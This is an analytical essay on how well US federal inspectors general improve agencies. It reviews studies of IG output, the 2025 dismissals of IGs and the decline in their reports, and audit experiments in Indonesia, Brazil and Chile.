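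Neither rule would identify a technical finding. More training would not stop a thief who had enough stolen information to pass every identity check. Auditors could discover this weakness by testing the checks, and a coder would have to record whether they did.

### Other problems with counting

Reports also differ in size and importance. The IG at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) published three reports on how well organizations guarded against fraud in HUD-funded programs. One covered $38.5 billion in rental assistance in New York City, another a $20 billion disaster recovery program in Puerto Rico, and the third $727.5 million in emergency grants. They count as three reports, but the IG could have published them as one. Weighting them by money would give the third about 1 percent of the total weight, even if its findings were the worst.

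Coders may not be able to rely on the auditors' own descriptions. In *Inspectors General* (1988), GAO reviewed 18 audit reports by the IG at Health and Human Services and found that seven did not accurately reflect the audit's objectives and eight did not adequately show the causes of the problems they described. A coder who classified those reports by their stated objectives could have been wrong about more than a third of them, though this was a small sample from one office and auditing standards have changed since then.

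Two people who apply the same rule will also disagree about some findings, and their percentage of agreement can overstate how consistently they apply it. If each coder labels 80 percent of findings as compliance findings, they would agree 68 percent of the time even if they assigned the labels at random in that proportion (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Actual agreement of 84 percent would be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that adjusts for chance agreement, would be 0.5, which is too low to support a precise estimate.

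The examples in CIGIE's annual report would be much easier to count, but CIGIE chose them for display. The report for fiscal 2025 has 15 highlights. Nine describe investigations of fraud, bribery, theft or drug trafficking, and the other six are reviews of subjects such as grant monitoring, improperly waived debts and harassment. None is mainly about whether a program gave the public the benefit Congress intended, although a generous coder might include a review of how the Department of Homeland Security tracks people whose permission to stay in the country has expired. Neither of the Health and Human Services evaluations that Niskanen admired is included. Because of how they were chosen, the highlights are poor evidence of what IGs usually find, though they are good evidence of what CIGIE thinks will impress the President and Congress.

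Even an accurate count would not prove that IGs prefer compliance findings, because agencies may break a lot of rules. If an agency has 90 broken rules and 10 failing programs, auditors who detect half of each will report 45 compliance findings and 5 performance findings. Compliance then makes up 90 percent of their findings, even though they detect both kinds of problem at the same rate. To show a bias, a researcher would need the detection rate for each kind, which requires some other way of learning what the auditors missed.

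### A better count

A researcher could produce a useful estimate at modest cost using reports from Oversight.gov, CIGIE's public website. The Congressional Research Service describes the site as containing most IG reports issued since 2014, and Congress has required most IGs to take part since 2020. However, IGs decide which reports to post, so the researcher would have to check individual offices' websites for missing ones. Classified work would still be unavailable.

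A random sample of 400 reports from one year would estimate the share with a performance finding to within about five percentage points. The researcher should sample required reviews, other audits and evaluations separately, and include extra evaluations because there are fewer of them. The results should then be weighted by each type's share of all reports. A second sample from several years earlier would show whether the mix had changed.

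Two coders should read each report without seeing its title or the other coder's answers. For each finding, they would record the criterion and the effect separately, so that the refund-check case counts as both compliance and performance. They would also record whether the auditors tested the system themselves. If each report takes three hours to code, the first sample would take 2,400 hours, a little more than one person's working year.

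The researcher should publish the results by finding and by report, along with the coders' kappa and the number of findings that fit both categories. If IGs supplied the staff hours spent on each report, the researcher could also weight the reports by effort.

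## Comparisons between offices and over time

If IGs improve agencies, agencies with stronger IG offices should improve more. No published study appears to test this directly. Researchers have instead compared offices by what they produce, such as money recovered, criminal charges and audit reports. The mass dismissal of IGs in 2025 may eventually allow a better test, though a difficult one.

### Political appointees and financial returns

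In *Political appointees as barriers to government efficiency and effectiveness*, Hudak and Wallack (2016) asked whether political appointees hinder IGs. They had reason to suspect so. In August 2014, 47 of the 72 federal IGs signed a letter to Congress complaining that agencies had refused, delayed or restricted their access to documents, which auditors need in order to question spending.

Hudak and Wallack collected figures for 19 large IG offices from 2004 to 2014 and divided the money from each office's audits and investigations by its budget. They compared these returns with the ratio of political appointees to career managers in the agency, the number of appointees, and the number who needed Senate confirmation. Offices in agencies with more appointees had lower returns on all three measures, and the relationship was strongest for Senate-confirmed appointees.

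The correlation between appointees and returns was still fairly weak. Among IG offices with above-average staff sizes, it was −0.07 for the ratio of appointees to managers and −0.40 for Senate-confirmed appointees. Among smaller offices, it was −0.04 and −0.22. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the ratio accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in returns in either group, and Senate-confirmed appointees account for at most 16 percent.

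Brookings' *Political appointees harm the integrity and efficiency of government*, a shorter version of the study, reports that the Department of Education had the highest ratio, 2.1 appointees for each career manager, and that its IG returned $6 per dollar spent, compared with an average of $13. It also reports that the Social Security Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs had very low ratios and the two highest returns, about $40 and $31 per dollar.

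Other offices don't fit this pattern. Housing and Urban Development had the third-highest ratio and also the third-highest return, 26 to 1. The tax IG at the Treasury dealt with almost no appointees and returned only 1.8 to 1. Across the 19 offices' averages in Hudak and Wallack's charts, the correlation between the ratio and the return is about −0.24. Without Social Security and Veterans Affairs, it is roughly zero. This calculation is cruder than theirs, which used yearly figures, but it shows how much the correlation depends on those two agencies. Both pay benefits to millions of people, so auditors have plenty of errors to find whoever runs the agency.

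The returns aren't fully comparable. Hudak and Wallack used the money an audit brought in if the office reported it, the amount managers had agreed to if it didn't, and in rare cases the amount the auditors had originally recommended. An office that reports only recommended amounts will look better than one that reports the money brought in.

They also expected small offices to be more vulnerable to political pressure, since an appointee would need to influence fewer people. Instead, the correlations were larger in bigger offices. When they redefined a small office as one with few staff relative to its agency, they found the expected pattern: Senate-confirmed appointees had more than four times as strong an effect in understaffed offices. The new definition may well be better, but researchers who try a second definition after the first doesn't show what they expected are more likely to find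 a pattern by chance. With 19 offices, reclassifying one or two near the dividing line could also change the result.

### Staffing and efficiency

In *Federal Offices of Inspectors General*, Yuen (2019) studied 40 offices with law enforcement powers over fiscal years 2016 to 2018. He compared each office's staffing, measured as employees per million dollars of its agency's budget, with its criminal charges, financial recoveries and questioned costs per employee.

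Offices with more staff relative to the agency's budget had higher recoveries per employee. Charges were not significantly related to staffing in any year. Questioned costs were significantly related to staffing in 2016 and 2018 but not in 2017, and Yuen concluded that there was no relationship overall.

The result for recoveries depends on very few offices. In fiscal 2017 one office recovered $93 million per employee, while the average for all 40 was $3.1 million. That office accounts for about three-quarters of the sum of the 40 figures. A line fitted to such data can give absurd predictions. For fiscal 2018, Yuen's line predicted that the IG's office at Health and Human Services (HHS) would recover minus $2.5 million per employee, but it recovered $1.8 million.

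Yuen also looked for an ideal staffing level using data envelopment analysis, which scores each office by its output relative to the resources it uses and gives the best performers a score of 1. When there are several outputs, the method weights them for each office in whatever way gives that office its highest score.

The HHS office scored 1 in all three years, although it had the fewest employees of any office relative to its agency's budget, about 1.4 for every billion dollars. Taken literally, this suggests that other IGs have too many staff. But the result owes a lot to how Yuen defined his measures. He divided staff by the agency's budget to get the input, and divided results by staff to get the outputs. For a single output, an office's efficiency is therefore:

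(results ÷ IG staff) ÷ (IG staff ÷ agency budget) = results × agency budget ÷ IG staff²

Suppose two IG offices each have 100 employees and bring 50 criminal charges a year, but one oversees an agency with a budget of $1 billion and the other an agency with a budget of $100 billion. The second office scores 100 times as high, although both do equally well. An office's score could also rise because Congress expanded the agency, without any change in the IG's work.

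Yuen suggests that HHS scores well partly because it runs Medicare and Medicaid, where spending came to nearly $1.3 trillion in 2017 and many frauds are fairly simple to prove. He cautions offices against treating his efficient range as a target. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, interprets a low ratio in the opposite way, concluding from a comparison of IGs' spending with their agencies' spending that the Social Security IG appears undersized. Congress can't use either ratio to determine how many auditors Social Security needs, because that depends on what an additional auditor would find.

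Yuen also found that offices with high questioned costs per employee had neither more nor fewer charges and recoveries per employee than other offices. This is some evidence against the idea that investigations crowd out audits. But questioned costs mostly come from compliance findings, so Yuen's data can't show whether investigations crowd out audits of performance.

### Appointment and independence

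Kempf and Cabrera (2019), in *The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General*, asked whether the legal protections Congress gave IGs keep politics out of their work. They counted the audits completed and investigations closed by 54 offices in 21 rounds of semiannual reports, from April 2005 to September 2015. They reasoned that if the protections work, an office's output should not change much when a new president takes office or a different party wins Congress.

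Offices with an IG appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate produced more than offices with an IG appointed by the agency head. Output also varied with who was president and how close the office was to the president. Audits and investigations followed different patterns, and Kempf and Cabrera think this may mean that audits are more political. They stress that they have no evidence of a president, Congress or an agency head directing an IG's work.

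The difference between types of appointment is hard to interpret because Congress didn't assign them at random. Presidents mostly appoint the IGs of large agencies, which have more to audit. Researchers can adjust for size, but offices rarely change their type of appointment, so researchers can rarely compare an office's output before and after a change. The variation between presidents also has innocent explanations. A new president brings new programs, and IGs might complete fewer audits for a few years because they have moved to larger ones.

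In his study of report topics, Drolc made a similar comparison and found, as one would expect, that offices cover a wider variety of issues when they have larger budgets.

### Outputs instead of outcomes

All these studies explain differences in what IGs produce, so they can't show whether agencies improved. A successful IG could look bad in them, because an agency that follows good advice leaves its IG fewer costs to question and fewer frauds to pursue.

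A researcher could instead compare agencies' error rates, such as the share of payments they get wrong. But Congress is likely to give more auditors to agencies in trouble, so an agency may have many auditors because its error rate was already high. Researchers therefore need a change in oversight that has little to do with how well the agencies were already performing.

### The dismissals of 2025

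In January 2025, the first week of his second term, President Trump fired most of the IGs at the largest agencies. The counts differ slightly. NOTUS's *House Democrats Call for a Probe Into Inspector General Vacancies* gives 17. A report by the minority on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee gives 18, plus the IG of the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), whom the President fired soon afterward. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) counts only Senate-confirmed IGs and finds that he removed 15 of the 25 then serving.

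The Partnership for Public Service's *President Trump’s firing of inspectors general threatens government accountability and efficiency* reported that over 75 percent of the presidentially appointed posts had become vacant. According to Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the dismissals, IG offices lost about 12 percent of their staff overall. The average loss in Cabinet departments was 19 percent by May 2026. Public Citizen also reported that the administration tried to shut down CIGIE in September 2025.

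In an analysis corrected in August 2026, the Partnership for Public Service compared the Cabinet offices' output from October 2025 to March 2026 with their average for 2020 to 2024. Audit reports fell 15 percent, and the average office issued 25 percent fewer investigative reports. Eleven departments issued fewer audit reports and two issued more. Education had the largest drop, 66 percent.

It would be natural to blame the dismissals for all of this, but IGs were already publishing fewer reports.

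### The longer decline in reports

According to CIGIE, IGs issued 3,828 audit and evaluation reports in fiscal 2017, 2,685 in 2019 and 2,217 in 2023. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities gives 2,042 for fiscal 2024, and CIGIE gives 1,999 for fiscal 2025. Nearly all of this decline came before the dismissals.

The early part of the series may not be comparable with the rest. A fall of 30 percent in two years suggests that IGs or CIGIE changed which reports they count, for example by leaving out contract audits that other auditors had performed. Office closures can't explain the fall, because there were 73 federal IG offices when Yuen wrote in 2019 and CIGIE still counted over 70 in fiscal 2025, although the Congressional Research Service notes that no special IGs (temporary offices Congress set up for subjects such as Afghan reconstruction) now operate. Until someone establishes why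 the number fell, it is safer to start comparisons from 2019.

From fiscal 2019 to 2024, the number of reports fell by about 5.3 percent a year. At that rate, IGs would have issued about 1,930 reports in fiscal 2025. They issued 1,999, so the dismissals had no visible effect on the government-wide total that year. This isn't surprising, because the dismissals came almost four months into the fiscal year, when auditors had probably already begun many of that year's reports.

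The same trend could account for the later fall in the Cabinet departments. If their output had also been shrinking by 5.3 percent a year, it would have been about 19 percent below the 2020 to 2024 average by the winter of 2025–26 without any dismissals, compared with the actual fall of 15 percent. The Cabinet offices may have had a different trend from the government as a whole, so the dismissals may still have had an effect, but the 15 percent fall is poor evidence of one.

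The federal government also shut down for 43 days in October and November 2025, about a quarter of the six months that the Partnership for Public Service examined. The Partnership's August correction accounted for the shutdowns in comparing how quickly offices released their semiannual reports, and revised the audit figures for Veterans Affairs. But the Partnership still compared audit counts from a half-year that included a long shutdown with a five-year average.

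The fall in investigative reports is more informative because it was steepest where offices had lost the most people. Treasury's IG office lost 31 percent of its staff, and its investigative reports fell by 55 percent. Education's lost 28 percent of its staff and its reports fell by 54 percent, while Housing and Urban Development's lost 25 percent and its reports fell by 59 percent. The Partnership points out that most investigations are discretionary, so an office short of staff can drop them more easily than audits that the law requires. This is a reasonable explanation, though three offices are too few to prove it.

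Other outputs tell a different story, as the government-wide figures from CIGIE and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities show:

| Output | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, inspection and evaluation reports | 2,217 | 2,042 | 1,999 |
| Successful prosecutions | 4,318 | 3,675 | 3,957 |
| Successful civil actions | 1,106 | 1,015 | 1,332 |

Prosecutions and civil actions both rose in the year of the dismissals. Suspensions and debarments also rose, from 2,907 in fiscal 2023 to 3,804 in fiscal 2025, while the number of investigations IGs closed fell from 19,755 to 15,916. Neither the drop in closed investigations nor the rise in civil actions is firm evidence for or against the dismissals, since a case that ends in court in 2025 may have begun years earlier.

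### A before-and-after test

The dismissals could still serve as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some organizations and not others. A researcher would compare agencies that lost their IG with agencies that kept theirs, before and after January 2025. As in the hospital example, the change in the second group stands in for the counterfactual. If the improper payment rate rose by 3 percentage points at agencies that lost their IG and by 1 point at the others, the estimated effect would be 2 points, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

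Agencies' regular estimates of improper payments are an unreliable way to compare performance before and after the dismissals, because IGs check those estimates. If a weakened IG stops challenging an agency's optimistic estimate, the reported rate could fall while the real one rises. It would be better for someone outside the agency, such as GAO, to examine a random sample of payments from before and after the dismissals. A researcher should also follow program results that don't depend on the IG's work, such as how long veterans wait for care or how many trainees find jobs.

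The effects of the dismissals would take time to appear. An audit can take a year, and the average recommendation stays open for about two more, so many programs in 2026 are still benefiting from work that IGs did before the dismissals. A study that ended in 2026 could easily miss a real effect. By 2028, problems would have had more time to build up, but so would other changes that could affect the results.

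A more serious problem with the comparison group is that the President dismissed IGs at nearly all the largest agencies. The offices of the 19 dismissed IGs on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's list had claimed over $50 billion in monetary impact in fiscal 2024, out of a government-wide total of about $71 billion. The only Cabinet departments missing from the list are Justice and Homeland Security. Homeland Security is a poor comparison because its budget has grown drastically and its IG's office went through three funding lapses in fiscal 2026. Most of the remaining agencies are much smaller, so changes at an agency like the Peace Corps are a doubtful guide to what would have happened at the Pentagon without the dismissal.

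Some dismissals were also responses to the IG's own work. According to Public Citizen, several closely followed reports criticizing the administration or IGs' disclosures to Congress. If an IG is dismissed for exposing a failing program, the program's later failure is weak evidence of the effect of losing the IG. This is a bigger problem for individual dismissals, such as the one at USAID, than for the January dismissals, which covered so many agencies at once that they can hardly all have been responses to particular reports.

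The administration was cutting the agencies at the same time. If a department loses its IG and a quarter of the clerks who check claims, and then pays more claims wrongly, the loss of the clerks is at least as likely an explanation as the loss of the IG. A researcher could compare agencies with similar staff cuts, but the agencies with the deepest cuts often lost their IG too, which leaves few suitable pairs. Where the administration closed whole programs, IGs also had less to audit.

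The dismissals may also have affected the agencies that kept their IG. IG staff told the Senate committee that the dismissals had hurt morale and that some staff feared for their offices' independence. The remaining IGs may become more cautious after seeing so many colleagues dismissed. Oversight would then weaken in both groups, and comparing them would understate the damage.

No published study appears to have estimated how the dismissals affected agencies' performance. House Democrats have asked GAO to examine how the vacancies affect IGs' work, NOTUS reported. An answer would be useful, but it would mostly concern IGs' outputs.

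Older vacancies might provide cleaner evidence, since many followed ordinary retirements and resignations. In GAO's 2018 survey of IGs about vacancies, most of the permanent IGs who responded didn't think acting IGs were inherently less independent, but said they appeared less independent, especially when applying for the permanent job. As Hudak and Wallack recount, Charles Edwards was seeking the permanent post while he was acting IG at Homeland Security, and a Senate subcommittee found in 2014 that he had altered or delayed reports to accommodate department officials. Checking whether agencies' error rates tended to rise during long vacancies would provide better evidence than the survey or the Edwards case.

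Another approach would be to compare programs within one agency. When an IG's office loses staff, it has to cancel some planned audits. A researcher could compare the programs whose audits were canceled with those audited on schedule, since both groups would have gone through the same cuts and the same change of IG. However, IGs probably keep the audits they consider most urgent, so the programs they skip would be in better shape to begin with. An IG could solve this by choosing at random which audits to postpone, which would make the comparison an experiment.

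## Experiments on whether audits improve public services

Choosing audit targets by lottery avoids the main weakness of comparisons between offices, which is that agencies already in trouble may get more auditors. If a government audits a random half of its road projects, the other half shows roughly what would have happened without the audits. No such experiment appears to exist for a federal IG. Researchers have run experiments, or found close substitutes, in countries such as Indonesia, Brazil, Chile and Pakistan, often with a national audit office that checks local governments.

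### Audits and missing money

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken studied 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically about $8,800. The national audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. After the villages had won the money but before construction began, Olken told those in randomly chosen subdistricts that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. He assigned audits to whole subdistricts because officials in nearby villages talk to each other, and an audit next door might have worried those in the comparison villages too.

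Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. He sent engineers to dig ten small holes in each road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, while surveyors collected local prices and wages. Missing spending was the gap between what a village reported spending and what the engineers estimated it had spent. Because some sand always blows off the truck, Olken also built four short test roads to measure ordinary losses.

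In villages with the usual small chance of an audit, 27.7 percent of spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2 percent where an audit was certain. The difference is 8.5 percentage points with a standard error of 4.4, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 17 points. Including culverts, retaining walls and similar works gives a slightly larger and more certain estimate of 9.1 points. One analysis that compares villages only within the groups Olken used for the random draw gives just 4.8 points for the roads alone. The audits probably reduced theft substantially, perhaps by 30 percent, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

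The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce missing spending. Auditors visited some villages both during and after construction and the rest only afterward, and missing spending fell about as much in both groups. This is direct evidence of deterrence, which IGs' own statistics can't provide. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* notes that people often considered the audit agency itself corrupt, which makes the result more impressive.

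Officials may have partly made up for the lost income. In villages facing an audit, relatives of project officials got more of the paid jobs, and the auditors didn't check for family ties. The hiring could also have been innocent, since an official who fears an audit might want workers he can trust.

Audits can also weaken other kinds of oversight. Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials explain their spending, which had little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a later paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, built on his experiment and found that involving villagers cut missing spending substantially, but only where there was no audit. They argue that villagers participate less when they can leave the job to auditors. If employees and journalists do the same when an agency has an IG, the IG adds less oversight than its findings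 suggest.

Brazil's experiment is much larger. Since 2003 the federal comptroller has drawn municipalities in a public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to check how it used federal money. By February 2015 the comptroller had audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compares municipalities that were being audited again with those being audited for the first time. Both groups faced the same chance of an audit beforehand, so the main systematic difference between them was the earlier audit.

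Municipalities that had been audited before had about 8 percent less corruption, measured by the number of irregularities the comptroller classed as moderate or severe. They were also 20 percent more likely to face later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction. In places with local media, each additional audited neighbor reduced corruption by another 7.5 percent, presumably because mayors heard about the audits on the radio. Using a model of how mayors weigh risks, Avis and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the total reduction to fear of legal consequences.

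The average municipality received 15 million reais a year in federal transfers, and auditors found that about 30 percent of audited funds were diverted. At that rate, the municipality would lose 4.5 million reais a year, and an 8 percent reduction in that loss would save 360,000 reais. Avis and colleagues estimate annual savings of 567,135 reais when they include the effect on neighboring municipalities.

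This 8 percent is not directly comparable to Olken's 30 percent because every municipality in the Brazilian comparison still faced the lottery. The estimate covers only the lasting effect of a past audit and leaves out whatever the program deters everywhere. But the measure of corruption is weaker than Olken's because it comes from the auditors. Mayors who had been through an audit might have stolen as much and hidden it better. Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no support for it, but they had no independent physical measurements like those Olken's engineers made by digging holes in the roads.

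In another Brazilian experiment, the comptroller told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This increased their audit risk by about 20 percentage points. In *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) found less waste and corruption in local purchasing. Avis and colleagues give the reduction as about 20 percent of the affected purchases.

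If deterrence were proportional to risk, Olken's result would imply a reduction of only about 6 percent for a 20-point increase. The first increases in risk may matter most, or Brazilian mayors may have had more to fear than Indonesian villagers. Knowing which explanation is right would help an audit office decide how thinly to spread its staff, but two experiments in different countries aren't enough to determine that.

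Newer work has improved the measurement of corruption more than the evidence on audits' effects. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) measures corruption from the wording of the Brazilian program's audit reports, which cover 2,194 inspections from 2003 to 2011. Researchers could use such a measure to study more audits at less cost, but it would still depend on what the auditors noticed and wrote down.

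### Paperwork as a sign of theft

The Indonesian auditors' reports resembled the ones that critics of IGs complain about. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90 percent of the villages they visited, and an administrative problem in 80 percent. Half the villages kept their daily spending ledger incorrectly. In 38 percent, officials hadn't followed the procedure for choosing suppliers, and in 28 percent they lacked documents showing that materials had arrived.

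Olken compared the auditors' compliance scores with the engineers' separate estimates of missing money. A village whose paperwork scored one standard deviation better had 5.5 percentage points less missing spending (standard error 2.7). The auditors' scores for the physical condition of the road didn't predict missing money. People who steal from a road project evidently tend to keep poor records, or poor records make it easy for others to steal.

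The number of procedural findings in a report doesn't show whether the auditor is wasting time. But Olken's experiment also shows the limits of paperwork. Someone had to dig to find out how much rock was in a road. In one village, the auditors could find no receipt for 300 sacks of cement, which was suspicious but didn't prove theft. Olken thinks this kind of evidence was usually too weak for a prosecution, which may explain why nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when officials knew an audit was coming.

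### Less theft without better services

Less theft should help villagers get a road they can use in the rainy season. Olken's estimates suggest that the saved money went into materials and labor, although this part of the result isn't statistically significant. He found no improvement in inexpensive aspects of quality, such as how well the builders compacted the surface and what size and shape of rock they used. The audits probably produced roads with more rock in them but no better workmanship.

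In Brazil, Avis and colleagues found no evidence that an earlier audit reduced mismanagement, which the comptroller records separately from corruption. Mismanagement includes incomplete documents, but also improper storage of food and medical equipment, which can hurt people. Audits make theft riskier, but they don't train clinic staff to store supplies properly.

Corruption can't always be separated from poor service. In the municipality of Urbano Santos, auditors visited three schools that were supposed to provide lunches with federal money. One had served none for a year, and the other two had missed a month. The comptroller classed this as moderate corruption. Preventing it would feed children, so a fall in corruption could mean better services. But a count of irregularities doesn't show whether the lunches arrived, so researchers have to measure that separately.

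In *Is Corruption Good for Your Health?*, Lichand, Lopes and Medeiros (2016) studied how audits affected health care. They combined Brazil's audit lottery with a difference-in-differences comparison, the method used in the hospital example. Corruption in health spending fell. According to Avis and colleagues, it fell by 5.4 percent in municipalities next to an audited one. But health services got worse by measures such as hospital beds and immunization coverage. Officials had cut spending so much that corruption per dollar spent rose.

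The cuts have two plausible reasons. Some officials may have bought medical supplies partly because they could take a share, and lost interest when that became dangerous. Others may have been honest but afraid that an auditor would treat a paperwork mistake as a crime. The right response depends on the reason. Auditors could reassure honest officials by treating small errors leniently, but that would not get corrupt officials to buy vaccines.

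In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Corruption vs. Pollution*, Lichand compares corruption to pollution, which a society can reduce but may not be able to eliminate without giving up too much. He accepts that a government can stop the police from selling weapons to drug dealers without losing anything useful. He thinks purchasing by local officials is different because they would provide much less without some corruption.

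That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the result depends on the two groups of places having similar trends, which a lottery alone doesn't guarantee when audits also affect neighboring places. Zamboni and Litschig also looked at services in their audit-risk experiment and found no evidence that primary health care became better or worse. Their experiment was temporary and relied largely on what patients reported, so it could have missed a slow decline in hospital beds.

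Audits can also benefit people these measures don't cover. Colonnelli and Prem (2021) found that audits improved the performance of firms, which might compete more easily when officials can't reserve contracts for friends. Still, the evidence that audits reduce theft is much stronger than the evidence that they improve services, and the most direct evidence on health is mixed or unfavorable.

### How a checklist discouraged auctions in Chile

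The best evidence that compliance checks can distort officials' choices comes from government purchasing in Chile. A hospital or school there can buy supplies through a public auction, in which any qualified firm may bid, or through a direct contract with a supplier it picks. A direct contract requires a justification, such as an emergency, and one or three quotes. The government had been encouraging auctions because they are more open and competitive.

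Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, studied how audits in 2011 and 2012 affected this choice. Chile's national comptroller used a secret score to help decide whom to audit. Medium-risk public bodies that scored just above a cutoff were more likely to be audited than those just below it. The two groups were otherwise similar, and hospitals couldn't arrange to fall on one side of the cutoff because they didn't know it existed. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, gives less secure evidence than a lottery would, and its results apply mainly to bodies near the cutoff.

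Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an audit by 16 to 19 percentage points. It reduced the share of spending that went through auctions by 6.9 to 8.9 points and raised the share going to direct contracts by 6.1 to 7.7 points. This surprised the comptroller's leaders, who had expected that audits, if they had any effect, would encourage auctions.

The effect of an audit must be larger than these figures, since crossing the cutoff led to an audit in fewer than one case in five. Simple scaling implies that an audit reduces the auction share by 38 to 49 points. Gerardino and colleagues warn against trusting this range because the cutoff predicts audits too weakly for a reliable estimate, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

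They explain it by the number of steps in each procedure. In an auction, an officer has to write the specifications, publish the criteria, score every bid and document the award. A direct contract skips most of this. The comptroller's checklist follows the regulations, so it has 53 checks aimed especially at auctions and only four to seven aimed at direct contracts. If officers occasionally make mistakes at any step, then:

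expected findings = steps checked × chance of a mistake at each step × chance that auditors detect it

An officer who switches to direct contracts reduces the first term and gets fewer findings without becoming any more careful. To see whether this happened in practice, the comptroller carried out extra audits in 2015 and recorded every check on 105 contracts at 18 public bodies:

| | Auction | Direct contract |
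|---|---|---|
| Average checks per contract | 51 | 19 |
| Average infractions found | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Infractions per 100 checks | 9 | 9 |
| Contracts with a formal follow-up investigation | 24% | 12% |

Dividing infractions by checks, as in the third row, shows that officers were no more careless in auctions but faced more checks. The complexity of the purchases does not seem to explain the difference in checks, which barely changes when Gerardino and colleagues account for price and type of product. About 90 percent of the difference comes from awarding the contract, where the two procedures differ, and little comes from delivery, where they are much the same.

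Officers learn what is on the checklist during an audit, when they find out which documents the auditors want. Afterward, they have to explain each infraction to their superiors. In a survey of 213 purchasing officers, fewer than 20 percent thought that dismissal, demotion or criminal penalties were very likely after an infraction. But 66 percent expected a reprimand, and 73 percent considered the consequences at least as bad as losing 5 percent of their salary. The response rate was only 27 percent, so officers with bad memories of an audit may be overrepresented.

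The justifications officers gave for direct contracts fit this explanation. More than half of the increase came from purchases they described as emergencies, which rose by 4 to 5 percentage points from about 1 percent of spending. Real emergencies shouldn't become more common at a secret cutoff. Emergencies are also the hardest justification for auditors to disprove, because a hospital can make almost any purchase urgent by delaying it.

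Gerardino and colleagues rejected two other explanations for the shift. The chance of an audit the next year was no lower after an audit, so they ruled out that officers had relaxed because they expected no second one. Officers also reported spending a median of five hours on an entire audit, too little to have left them too busy to run auctions. The shift shrank to about half its size in the second year. By then, some of the comparison group had also been audited, and word of the checklist may have spread.

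The switch reduced the share of spending that went through a process with more than three competitors by 5 to 8 percentage points. Large firms, firms from other regions and firms that had never sold to the same public body all won fewer contracts. Prices rose by 10 to 15 percent among products whose prices the researchers could compare, but this is weak evidence. Only about 2 percent of spending had a clear unit such as liters or kilograms, and within that group the researchers looked at the products with the largest changes in auction use.

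In interviews, American officials say that fear of the IG makes them timid. The Chilean study gives some causal support to a narrower claim, that officials avoid a procedure when it exposes them to more findings. In Chile, the procedure they avoided was the one with more safeguards. The study doesn't show that they stopped trying new ideas.

Auditors could reduce the distortion without giving up audits. They could check the same number of steps in each kind of purchase, choosing at random which steps of an auction to examine. They could audit more direct contracts, or use the time saved to check whether emergencies were real. They could also penalize minor auction errors less severely. Some of these changes would reduce the number of infractions found, which would make an office judged by its findings appear to perform worse.

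### Monitoring and discretion

Audits are only one way to monitor officials, and two other studies suggest that closer control can slow their work. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, used engineers' assessments of about 4,700 public projects in Nigeria, such as wells and clinics, and surveyed the organizations responsible for them. Organizations that gave their staff one standard deviation more autonomy completed 18 percent more of their work, while those that used one standard deviation more monitoring and incentives completed 14 percent less.

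These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way if managers watch staff more closely because projects are failing. The officials' own managers also did most of the monitoring. But the study's outcome measure is unusually good, because the engineers recorded whether anyone had built the well.

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) reports an experiment with about 600 purchasing officers in Punjab, Pakistan. Normally, government monitors had to approve the officers' purchases. The researchers gave a random group of officers more authority to buy without approval, and offered others bonuses for good performance. The extra authority lowered prices by 9 percent with no loss of quality. It helped most where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall, but worked better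 where the monitor was prompt.

This is strong evidence against slow monitors who can hold up a purchase, but weaker evidence against IGs, who examine spending mainly after the fact and cannot block it. An IG could still cause the same harm indirectly by recommending another approval after every failure. An agency that added these approvals would close the recommendations but might pay more for its supplies.

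### Whether the results apply to federal inspectors general

Chile is the closest match to the United States. Transparency International ranked it as the 20th least corrupt of 176 countries in 2012, one place behind the United States. Its comptroller is well funded and capable, and its purchasing officers worry more about their careers than about prison. Gerardino and colleagues also cite American federal and state audit guides as having more checks for auctions than for direct contracts. The distortion they found could easily occur in a federal agency, though nobody appears to have measured it there.

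The Indonesian and Brazilian results are harder to apply to federal programs, because a much larger share of the money was being stolen there. Suppose that theft takes 5 percent of a federal grant program, and that guaranteeing an audit would cut theft by 30 percent, as it did in Java. The saving would be 1.5 percent of spending, or $15 million on a billion-dollar program, compared with 8.5 percent in the Javanese villages. The audits might still pay for themselves, but any harm they did to the program's work would more easily outweigh the savings.

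Much of the waste in a well-run government may not be theft. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) estimated that over 80 percent of the waste in Italian public purchasing was passive, meaning officials overpaid without personally gaining from it. If American waste is similar, fear of punishment would address the smaller part of it. The Brazilian audits are consistent with this, since they reduced corruption but apparently not mismanagement.

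Penalties differ as well. Olken found that audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years, and his estimates imply that missing spending in those villages would fall to about 6 percent. In Brazil, Ferraz and Finan (2008) found that audit results affected how mayors fared at the polls, especially where local radio carried the news, as DemocracySpot's *Could Corruption Be Good For Your Health?* (2016) recounts. Federal managers don't stand for election, and the agency head they answer to may want an embarrassing report to disappear. Deterrence is more likely to carry over to contractors and grantees, whom the government can prosecute or bar from future business.

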